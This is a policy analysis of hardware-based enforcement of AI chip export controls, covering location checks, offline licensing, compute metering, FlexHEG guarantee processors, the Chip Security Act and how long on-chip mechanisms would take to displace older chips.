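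Tee and Happel propose a check that doesn't need the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, which affect the order in which parts of a chip finish when they race to update a shared counter. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record how each chip responded to many random starting numbers. Later, a landmark would pick one of those numbers and compare the chip's response with the record. In a test on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When Tee and Happel took the better match from two runs, they made no mistakes.

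The method isn't ready for timed checks, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, a signal could travel 4,350 km and back in the difference, which is farther than the roughly 3,800 km from Singapore to Shanghai. Tee and Happel still have to show that the results stay the same as a chip ages or heats up, and that nobody can imitate a chip with a simulation.

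An owner might also interfere with the network between the chip and the landmark, or take over a landmark and make it report false times. If the distance calculation assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light, a faster connection can't make a chip look closer than it is. Placing landmarks outside hostile countries and comparing many of them makes a false one easier to notice.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, even against a buyer backed by a government. That seems generous, because IAPS expects determined and sophisticated adversaries to get around it. Both sources think it would still catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the others. The low-tech methods alleged in the Company-1 case suggest that it would be a serious obstacle for many real smugglers.

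### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia's location technology uses delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers, which is the principle IAPS described. Nvidia planned to introduce the technology on its Blackwell chips.

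Customers choose whether to use the software. An honest cloud company might use it to find machines it had lost track of or to reassure a supplier. A smuggler would not install it, and the missing data would not raise suspicion, because plenty of honest customers won't install it either. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. To enforce export rules with the software, BIS would have to make it compulsory, receive the results and follow up on chips that stopped reporting.

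### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The White House gave the bill some support that July, when the administration's AI Action Plan called for exploring location checks on advanced chips.

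On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The revision gave the Commerce Department more time and much more discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares the two versions.

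| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism of the department's choice within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

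If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. The department would have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones and until December 2030 to require them.

Under the March version of the bill, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories count. News reports often call the bill a tracking mandate, but that description fits the original version better. Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. A legal attestation is a company's signed statement and is unrelated to a chip's cryptographic attestation. Company-1's executives allegedly falsified documents, so signed statements alone would be a poor defence against a similar scheme. They might also fall short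 of the bill's standard of "reliable verification" as far as practicable.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this, since the brokers allegedly had time to relabel the dummies before the government's visit. But the bill doesn't stop the department from insisting on audits at short notice.

The reporting rule would suit timed signals better. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not been illegally diverted. They would also have to report signs of tampering. A chip that responded too slowly, or not at all, could therefore lead to a report even if nobody had shown it was in China.

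Location checks could produce a lot of reports. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. If 1 per cent of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed has reportedly acquired failed to respond to a location check, those ten employees would have to follow up on 1,360 chips from that customer alone.

The first requirement would apply when someone exports or reexports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre, for example, would not be covered until it moved or changed hands. The bill would also let the department record the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks the department should be required to keep these records. They would make timed signals more useful, because officials would know where each chip is supposed to be.

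### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued three weeks before the committee's vote, opposed requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association, to which Nvidia belongs, said that rushing to legislate unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. In July 2025, CCIA, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress to have NIST, the government's standards agency, evaluate the technology with the industry first.

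Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him saying that the representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

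Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed his account, but it fits what Nvidia has said and done in public. By May 2025 the company had acknowledged that it could develop a system to transmit limited information about a chip's location, according to AI Frontiers, and seven months later it announced Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can almost certainly build a location check that works for honest customers, but Foster's account doesn't establish whether the check would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

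Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years for a system of this kind. The industry had good reason to object to the original 180-day deadline. That objection is weaker against the March version, which gives the department a year and lets it use techniques that are already feasible, including audits.

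### Would buyers trust the chips?

The industry worries that location checks would damage trust in American chips even if the engineering worked. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing American control over AI technology. CSIS compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal to build government access into encryption devices. Foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives without that access. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about suspected hidden controls in the H20.

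The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair, because that chip would have given officials a way to read private messages, while a timed signal shows them roughly where a machine is. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else, and may not want to take the US government's word for it.

Supporters think location checks would help American companies sell more. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies made this argument in a letter to Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The argument became stronger in November 2026, when buyers in Malaysia and four other countries became subject to licence requirements. A data-centre owner in Johor might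 dislike a location check but accept it in return for a faster licence. The argument is weaker in countries where buyers don't need a licence, because the check would add a burden with no obvious benefit to them.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the American armed forces. Congress nearly always passes this law, so legislators often add smaller bills to it. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's backing, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

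On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the new chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That week, senators of both parties asked Jensen Huang hostile questions about Megaspeed. The House's final version of the defence bill, dated 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

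The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny export licences for the B200, but it could change that policy on its own, which a law would prevent. Together, the three bills are meant to stop companies such as Nvidia and the Dutch toolmaker ASML from selling advanced AI chips and equipment to China.

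The package was not yet law on 9 December. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days, after which the President would still have to sign it. BIS can try location checks without waiting for the act. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS could make them a condition of export, and since November it has had licence applications from South-East Asia to which it could attach such conditions.

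## Chips that need a licence to keep running

A location check can show officials that a chip may be in China, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Offline licensing would let them stop it. A chip would work fully only while it has a valid digital licence, which a regulator could refuse to renew. Two American reports published in the same month of 2024 set out the proposal: CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues.

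The digital licence is a small file that the chip reads. It is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller, though BIS could link the two. For example, CNAS suggests updating the firmware of chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, so that each chip's digital licence depends on the terms of its export licence. Intel already sells similar licences under its On Demand scheme, which unlock extra functions in a processor (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

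The design uses licences that expire because a regulator can't be sure that an order to stop would reach the chip. The owner controls the chip's connections and could block the order. If the chip needs a new licence every month, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

### Inside the chip

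Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update. It works in four steps:

1. When the chip starts, a feature known as secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for an unused licence. Each licence names one chip and states how many clock cycles it may run. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the firmware holds the public key that checks the signature.
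3. The chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows a chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. That would last about a week at 1.7 billion ticks per second. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. But the count mainly measures time, so it doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or answering questions. Kulp and colleagues also considered metering energy, arithmetic and data transfers, which would reveal more about what the chip was doing.

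Each part of the design blocks a different way of cheating:

| Part | What it does | What the owner might otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature | Install firmware that ignores licences |
| Rollback protection | Rejects firmware older than a set version | Go back to firmware from before the licence rule |
| Regulator's signature | Shows that the licence is genuine | Write a false licence |
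| Chip's identity number | Ties the licence to one chip | Use one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence number | Must be higher than the last one used | Use the same licence again |

In Petrie's design, a chip without a licence does no work. In RAND's version, its performance falls to 1 per cent of normal, according to Ansari. At that speed, a training run that should take 145 days would take about 40 years.

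The record of used licences must be stored in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with 30-day licences. A chip in this design also loses the rest of its licence when it powers off, so every restart would use another fuse. The chip could instead request new permission from the regulator each time it starts. That would save fuses, but a data centre recovering from a power cut would have to wait for the regulator's replies.

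### How long should a licence last?

Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and that the regulator decides to cut off its owner just after issuing a 30-day licence. Before the chip stops, it can still perform:

4 × 10^14 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10^21 operations

A thousand chips could perform about 10^24, and 20,000 chips about 2 × 10^25, which is twice the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A shorter licence reduces this leakage but means more renewals for honest owners:

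| Licence length | Most that 1,000 chips can do after a refusal | Most that 20,000 chips can do | Licences per year for 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 7.3 million |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 | about 1 million |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 243,000 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 | about 81,000 |

Software could handle most renewals, but even a rare failure could disrupt a large training run, because the chips work in step and one that stops can hold up all the others. If 99.99 per cent of renewals arrived on time, a cluster of 20,000 chips would still have about two late ones in every round. Owners could keep a spare licence for each chip, but a refusal to renew might then take 60 days to stop a chip instead of 30. To prevent larger stockpiles, Petrie proposes that the regulator require cryptographic proof that a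 chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

If officials had to approve each renewal, a government shutdown that outlasted the licences would stop lawful data centres around the world. Automatic renewal would avoid that danger but would also help smugglers. A front company in Bangkok could request licences for chips it claimed to have and email the files to Shanghai. The people accused of falsifying leases and relabelling dummy servers in the Super Micro case could have falsified renewal requests too.

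Offline licensing therefore lets officials stop smuggled chips from running, but only after an inspection or a location check has detected the smuggling. If the Commerce Department had found the dummies in December 2025 and the missing servers had needed monthly licences, it could have refused to renew the licences. Without licensing, it could punish the people it caught but couldn't shut down the chips. A regulator could also require each chip to pass a location check before renewal, which would make it much harder for a smuggler to keep getting licences.

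The same mechanism could enforce safety rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of operations that a central authority would have to renew, so that the authority could halt large training runs in an emergency. With 30-day licences, a 145-day run would need five, so the authority could stop it at any of the four renewals. To decide well whether to renew, the authority would need to know what the chips were doing.

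### Limiting the connections between chips

A different approach leaves each chip running but stops large numbers of them from working together. Chips that train a model have to exchange huge updates with one another, while chips that run a chatbot mostly take in and send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. These chips could answer users' questions, but at the speed assumed above, they would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations of training on their own.

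O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit connections between chips. A manufacturer could lock chips into a fixed group before sale, or it could cap how many others each chip may connect to, with only a regulator able to raise the cap. A foreign buyer might prefer the fixed group to a licence, because it needs no renewals and gives nobody a way to shut the chips down later. However, the group would shrink over time unless there were a secure way to replace broken chips.

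The limit is hard to choose. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for comments, would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. At that speed, the terabyte of updates for a 500-billion-parameter model would take 17 minutes to send, compared with about a second over an H100's own links. This would make ordinary training impractical, because the chips exchange updates constantly. But the chips that trained INTELLECT-1 across distant sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a connection at the proposed limit could carry more than two terabytes.

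A much lower limit might still work, but Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the most advanced training without harming scientific computing. A cheat might also get around the limit without defeating it on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could act as bridges between groups. To defeat offline licensing, by contrast, a smuggler would have to unlock every chip.

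### Records for an inspector

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes letting chips train models freely while keeping evidence that an inspector can check afterwards. The firmware would briefly pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory. It would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy, and store the hash where the owner couldn't alter it. The timing would be random because an owner who could predict it could swap in a harmless model just before each copy.

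The owner would keep the full copies and a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the matching transcript. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training on machines they both trusted, to test whether the transcript could have produced the model. The inspector could then check how much computing the run used or whether the data included forbidden material, without taking the model away.

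The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Shavit assumes each chip works at its full speed of 10^15 operations per second, so the run would occupy about 4,030 chips, or 4 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds recent evidence is therefore:

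0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038

By the same calculation as for missing chips, the inspector needs to check about 59 chips a year, or about five a month, for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. A run of about 10^25 operations would use far fewer chips, so the inspector would have to check 771 a year to catch it.

These records would show what the chips had done, which a licence based on clock cycles can't. But they wouldn't stop the training run, and by the time an inspector found the evidence, the owner might have copied the finished model elsewhere. Shavit also leaves several problems open. Training rarely produces exactly the same result twice, so the inspector needs a test that allows for small differences but still catches a forged transcript. The firmware would also have to distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, or some chips would need exemptions.

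The method suits a government checking companies on its own territory, or countries that have agreed to inspect one another. It would do little about chips in Shanghai, because no American inspector could go there to read them.

### A second processor to watch the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG that combines records, licences and other rules. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a "guarantee processor" with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

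The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts and report only the conclusion. For example, if the chips in a training run performed 9 × 10^25 operations in total, a regulator might learn only that the figure was below 10^26. If the receipts accounted for all of a data centre's capacity, the owner could also show that it had done no other large run.

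The processor could also enforce rules. It might block a training run above a certain size unless the developer had a licence, or prevent a finished model from being sent to unapproved machines. Governments could change the rules through firmware updates, and chips that went without an update for, say, three months would stop working.

The commercial route is more modest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes among its options retrofits, firmware changes and repurposing the component that connects a server to the network. One such component could monitor a whole server, although a lock and a camera might have to replace the sealed case at first.

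Even a perfect guarantee processor could check only the calculation. A model that looks for security flaws does the same work whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and combine them into a system that would have exceeded the size limit if trained as one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges both problems and expects inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to remain necessary.

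These features would be expensive for a government that only wanted to disable smuggled chips. They make more sense for rival states that want to check each other's AI work without revealing their own. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider this the most distinctive use.

### What exists already

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI computing power as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Everything in the top category works without a new feature in the chip, such as inspections, export controls and cloud providers' records. The mechanisms that would run on the chip itself are less advanced:

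| Function | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Secret keys and attestation | Firmware and a network of landmark servers | Near-term |
| Offline licensing | Secure boot and rollback protection | Licence firmware, then stronger hardware | Needs research and development |
| Secure metering | Counters meant for finding faults | Counters that resist tampering | Needs research and development |
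| Training records | Signed firmware | Logging firmware and a reliable test of transcripts | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Open designs for security processors | A guarantee processor and sealed case | Needs research and development |
| Connection limits on the chip | Fast links between chips | Chips that enforce a limit | Speculative |

Petrie is more optimistic about offline licensing because the simple version is meant to need only firmware. Nvidia says in its product description that the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip must also have some protected memory, but Nvidia doesn't say how much is free. Ansari sets a higher standard, asking whether the mechanism would withstand an owner determined to break it. By that standard, firmware would be enough for a trial with cooperative buyers, but reliable enforcement against smugglers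 would need redesigned chips.

### Attacks on the chip

An attacker who owns a chip could take it to a laboratory and disturb its voltage while it checks its licence, measure its power use to work out a secret key, or edit its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The usual reply is that such attacks don't scale. Even a government with an excellent laboratory would struggle to edit circuits in 140,000 chips, CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. A later design that Ansari describes would make each attack harder by spreading 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable part of the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would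 have room for strong defences against voltage and power attacks.

The reply works for ion-beam attacks but is weaker for cheaper methods. Megaspeed's reported purchases averaged about $34,000 a chip, so a smuggler might pay another few thousand dollars to unlock one. A software flaw would be worse, because it could work on every chip at almost no cost. Petrie points out that if the manufacturer ever signs faulty firmware, owners can exploit the flaw indefinitely on chips they never update. An expiring licence could help if the regulator renewed it only for chips with up-to-date firmware.

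CNAS recommends starting with chips that show visible damage if someone tampers with them, and adding stronger protection later. The risk of visible damage would deter a cloud company in Malaysia that expected an inspection. But only a licensing mechanism that withstands tampering could stop a buyer in China who already knew the chips were illegal and would never let an inspector see them.

### The regulator's key

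Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could write valid licences for every smuggled chip, so the key would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence agencies. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware would be even more valuable, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that removed the licence check or damaged honest customers' chips.

Petrie proposes requiring several signatures on each licence, perhaps from two-thirds of a group of regulators. With three regulators, a thief would have to steal two keys, and renewals could continue if one regulator went offline. This would protect the licences but not the firmware, which the manufacturer would still sign alone unless it adopted a similar arrangement.

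Replacing a stolen signing key also involves a trade-off. If the public key that checks licences is part of the firmware, as in Petrie's design, the manufacturer can replace it with an update, but smugglers would refuse the update and keep using forged licences. If the public key is fixed in the silicon, it is safe from tampering but can't be replaced.

### When honest chips stop

A lapsed licence could interrupt a hospital's diagnostic system or a power company's forecasts as easily as a smuggler's training run. The cause might be a clerical error, a failed server or even one of the defences. Petrie would have a chip discard the rest of its licence if its meters gave different readings, so a faulty meter could stop an honest owner's chip.

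RAND's fallback to 1 per cent wouldn't help much, since a service that normally needed eight chips would need 800. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* offers a better answer, a "baseline ruleset" under which a chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster, for example, or run a model that regulators had already approved as safe. Hospitals could then keep using their chips, but nobody could use unlicensed chips for a large training run.

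This would be a good safeguard against dangerous training. It would be less suitable for export controls, because a smuggler could also use the baseline to run approved models. The baseline would also be hard to correct. Regulators might discover years later that a model they had approved was dangerous, but owners would have no reason to install an update that removes something their chips can already do.

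### China's summons over the H20

Offline licensing would also give the licensing government power over other countries' data centres. If the United States issued the licences, it could threaten to withhold them in a trade dispute that had nothing to do with smuggling or safety. Ansari considers this kind of political objection a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering.

China raised security concerns before any such mechanism was in use. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical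 evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

In a post published on 5 August, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips have kill switches. He argued that they should not have them either, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit such switches. He distinguished controls built into the hardware from optional software that customers manage themselves. Nvidia's optional Fleet Intelligence software fits the second description.

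A published licensing scheme would differ from a secret backdoor because buyers would know about the expiry date and could have experts examine the design. But Reber's argument about a single point of control still applies, especially to the signing keys. Buyers' consent would also mean little if every leading chip required a licence. Nvidia's commercial interest in opposing such a scheme doesn't make the security argument wrong.

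One way to limit abuse is to require the approval of several governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a majority of participating states could sign licences or rule changes, or that chips could report on their work without enforcing anything. Either arrangement would suit a treaty between the United States and China, but not American export controls, because Washington wants to deny China chips without anyone else's permission. Sharing control of the licences can reassure foreign buyers, but it requires a government to give up some of its power over the chips.

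### Lost sales

Customers who fear a shutdown may buy from someone else. The summons suggests that even discussing hardware controls can create suspicion, so Nvidia could lose sales without adding a licence check. It is hard to say how much this suspicion affected Chinese demand for the H20, because Beijing also wanted companies to buy domestic chips. An alleged security risk gave it a convenient reason to discourage them from buying Nvidia's.

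CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department reward chip designers for building in specified security features by promising to relax certain export restrictions, or not to extend them to more countries. An American company might gain more customers from the looser rules than it lost because buyers distrusted the features. The offer would be most convincing in places such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where sales of advanced chips have needed an American licence since 2023 and Chinese suppliers have few chips to offer.

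A licence requirement would probably be less effective in China. A buyer there might accept an expiring B200 if the alternative were no B200, but the Chinese government would have to let a foreign regulator decide every month whether the chip kept working. The government is unlikely to welcome that, given its response to a suspected off switch in the much weaker H20.

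## How long a shift to on-chip enforcement would take

Even if every buyer accepted chips with location checks or expiring licences, most of the world's AI computing power would come from chips without these features for some time. How long would depend on when manufacturers could supply the new chips and how soon those chips provided more computing power than the ones already sold.

### Firmware, new chips and tamper resistance

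New firmware would be the quickest option. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on a forecasting blog, says manufacturers could add basic location checks and offline licensing in months, though without strong security. Avellar and Grunewald list the location check among measures possible in about a year. Installing the update on chips already in use could take longer than writing it, because Nvidia can publish new firmware but the owner has to load it. A cloud company in Johor might load it to keep receiving new chips, but someone with smuggled chips in Shanghai would not.

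Firmware could still reach much of the existing stock. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, according to *Methodology*, the notes to Epoch AI's sales estimates. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 H100s, that is about 11 million H100 equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Google, Amazon and AMD would have to write firmware for their own chips. Google's chips make up a large part of the rest. Its supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

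A new circuit can only be added in a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and cite reports that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes three years from design to release. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building off-switches for the next generation of chips from standard circuit components, so factories wouldn't need a new manufacturing process.

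A new generation of chips can soon make up most sales. Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70 per cent of its data-centre computing revenue in the next. But sales of H100s and H200s then rose again, and Nvidia was still selling them in late 2025, three years after the H100's release. If a mandate covered only new designs, buyers who disliked on-chip enforcement could order the old ones. A mandate on all sales after a certain date would prevent that, but manufacturers would have to withdraw any design they couldn't adapt.

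Protection against an owner who attacks the chip is harder still. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, mostly to make tampering visible or impossible. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests subtracting about a year, given existing work by companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil, but its author is quite unsure. One problem, O'Gara and colleagues point out, is that an enclosure has to let an AI chip's heat escape without giving an attacker a way in.

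In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne aimed to have FlexHEG, their design for a second processor in a sealed case, ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year later Ansari still rated it as needing research and development, so that date now looks out of reach for the full design. A version that technicians could add to existing servers, perhaps by plugging it into a spare slot, might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years.

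New chips also take time to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years before an older generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development, and Ansari cites an estimate of about four years for wide deployment.

| Change | Development | Displacing older chips | Finished if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware | Months to about a year | Not needed | 2027, where owners install it |
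| Device added to existing servers | Under 2 years | Not needed | After 2028, depending on access to the servers |
| New circuits in the chip | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| Strong protection against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 years | 2032 to 2034 |

### How fast the share of new chips grows

A simple model shows why displacement takes years. Suppose that the computing power sold each year is g times the previous year's, that the total stock grows at the same rate, and that nobody retires a chip. If the stock is 1 when a mandate takes effect, it is g^t after t years. The old chips still account for 1 of that, so:

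share of computing power on chips made after the mandate = (g^t − 1) ÷ g^t = 1 − g^(−t)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts g at 2.5 since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. The stock has grown slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and a later figure for annual growth, published in November 2026, is 2.6-fold.

Growth may slow. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would then need a significant share of the world's electricity. If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, the computing power sold would still grow by about half each year, because performance per dollar has been improving at that rate. Growth by a factor of 1.4 a year would therefore mean that spending had stalled or fallen slightly.

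The table counts from the decision to impose a mandate, with and without two years to design the feature:

| Years after the decision | 2.5-fold growth, no delay | 2.5-fold growth, two-year delay | 1.4-fold growth, no delay | 1.4-fold growth, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 60% | 64% | 29% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 74% | 49% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 81% | 64% |

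Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years fits the faster case, in which the old chips' share would fall to 8 per cent after 2.7 years and 3 per cent after 3.9 years. With growth of 1.4-fold a year, the same fall would take 7 to 11 years if no chips wore out.

In practice chips wear out, and Epoch AI thinks they typically last three to six years. If owners retired every chip after six years, the share after three years of slow growth would be 73 per cent instead of 64. With fast growth the share would barely change, because few chips would be that old.

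The model also assumes that the mandate covers every new chip. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that are exported or change hands abroad. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a rule on exports might cover little more than a quarter of the computing power that manufacturers sell. That is enough for catching smugglers abroad but would be far too little for a safety rule, because most of the largest training runs would take place on chips the rule didn't cover.

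### Why the old chips still matter

The old chips' share falls only because the total grows; the chips still exist. If the stock of 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 grew 2.5-fold in a year, it would reach about 38 million by January 2027, and a mandate that began then would cover none of them. That stock would have 25 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, and would be enough for 1,900 clusters of 20,000 H100s.

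A two-year delay would make the uncovered stock much larger, at nearly 240 million H100 equivalents with 2.5-fold growth and about 75 million with 1.4-fold growth. Fast growth helps once the feature is in production, but until then it adds more uncovered chips.

CNAS therefore recommends building the features in early, even if governments don't use them immediately. Officials facing an emergency in 2031 could then switch on a control that was already in most chips, instead of waiting years for new chips. However, buyers would be installing a control before anyone had decided how it would be used. Chinese officials suspected the H20 of containing a similar control, and other customers might be just as wary.

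If the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, the old chips matter less each year. The computing power used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would grow 125-fold in three years, and a company with only old chips would fall behind.

Old chips become more of a problem for a government that wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability. If the computing power needed for that capability halves every eight months, it falls about 23-fold in three years, so a job that once took 20,000 H100s would take about 900. Even if 94 per cent of the world's computing power had the new feature, a developer could find 900 chips among the other 6 per cent.

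### What has to come first

On-chip checks depend on records that governments mostly don't have yet, above all a register that links each chip's identity key to an owner and an approved place.

A register could cover most computing power quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they presumably know where their chips are. The remaining 29 per cent would take much more work, and it includes the kinds of companies that appear in the smuggling cases. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that supply many small resellers around the world. The register would become inaccurate whenever a reseller sold a chip without updating it.

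The register also needs a reliable starting point. Scher and Thiergart's method is to establish where each chip is at one moment and monitor it from then on. For new chips, officials could start at the factory, where production is concentrated in a few companies. For the 38 million H100 equivalents already sold, they would need declarations from owners and inspections to verify those declarations. If a declaration was false, an on-chip check could keep confirming that the chip was in Singapore without revealing who really owned it.

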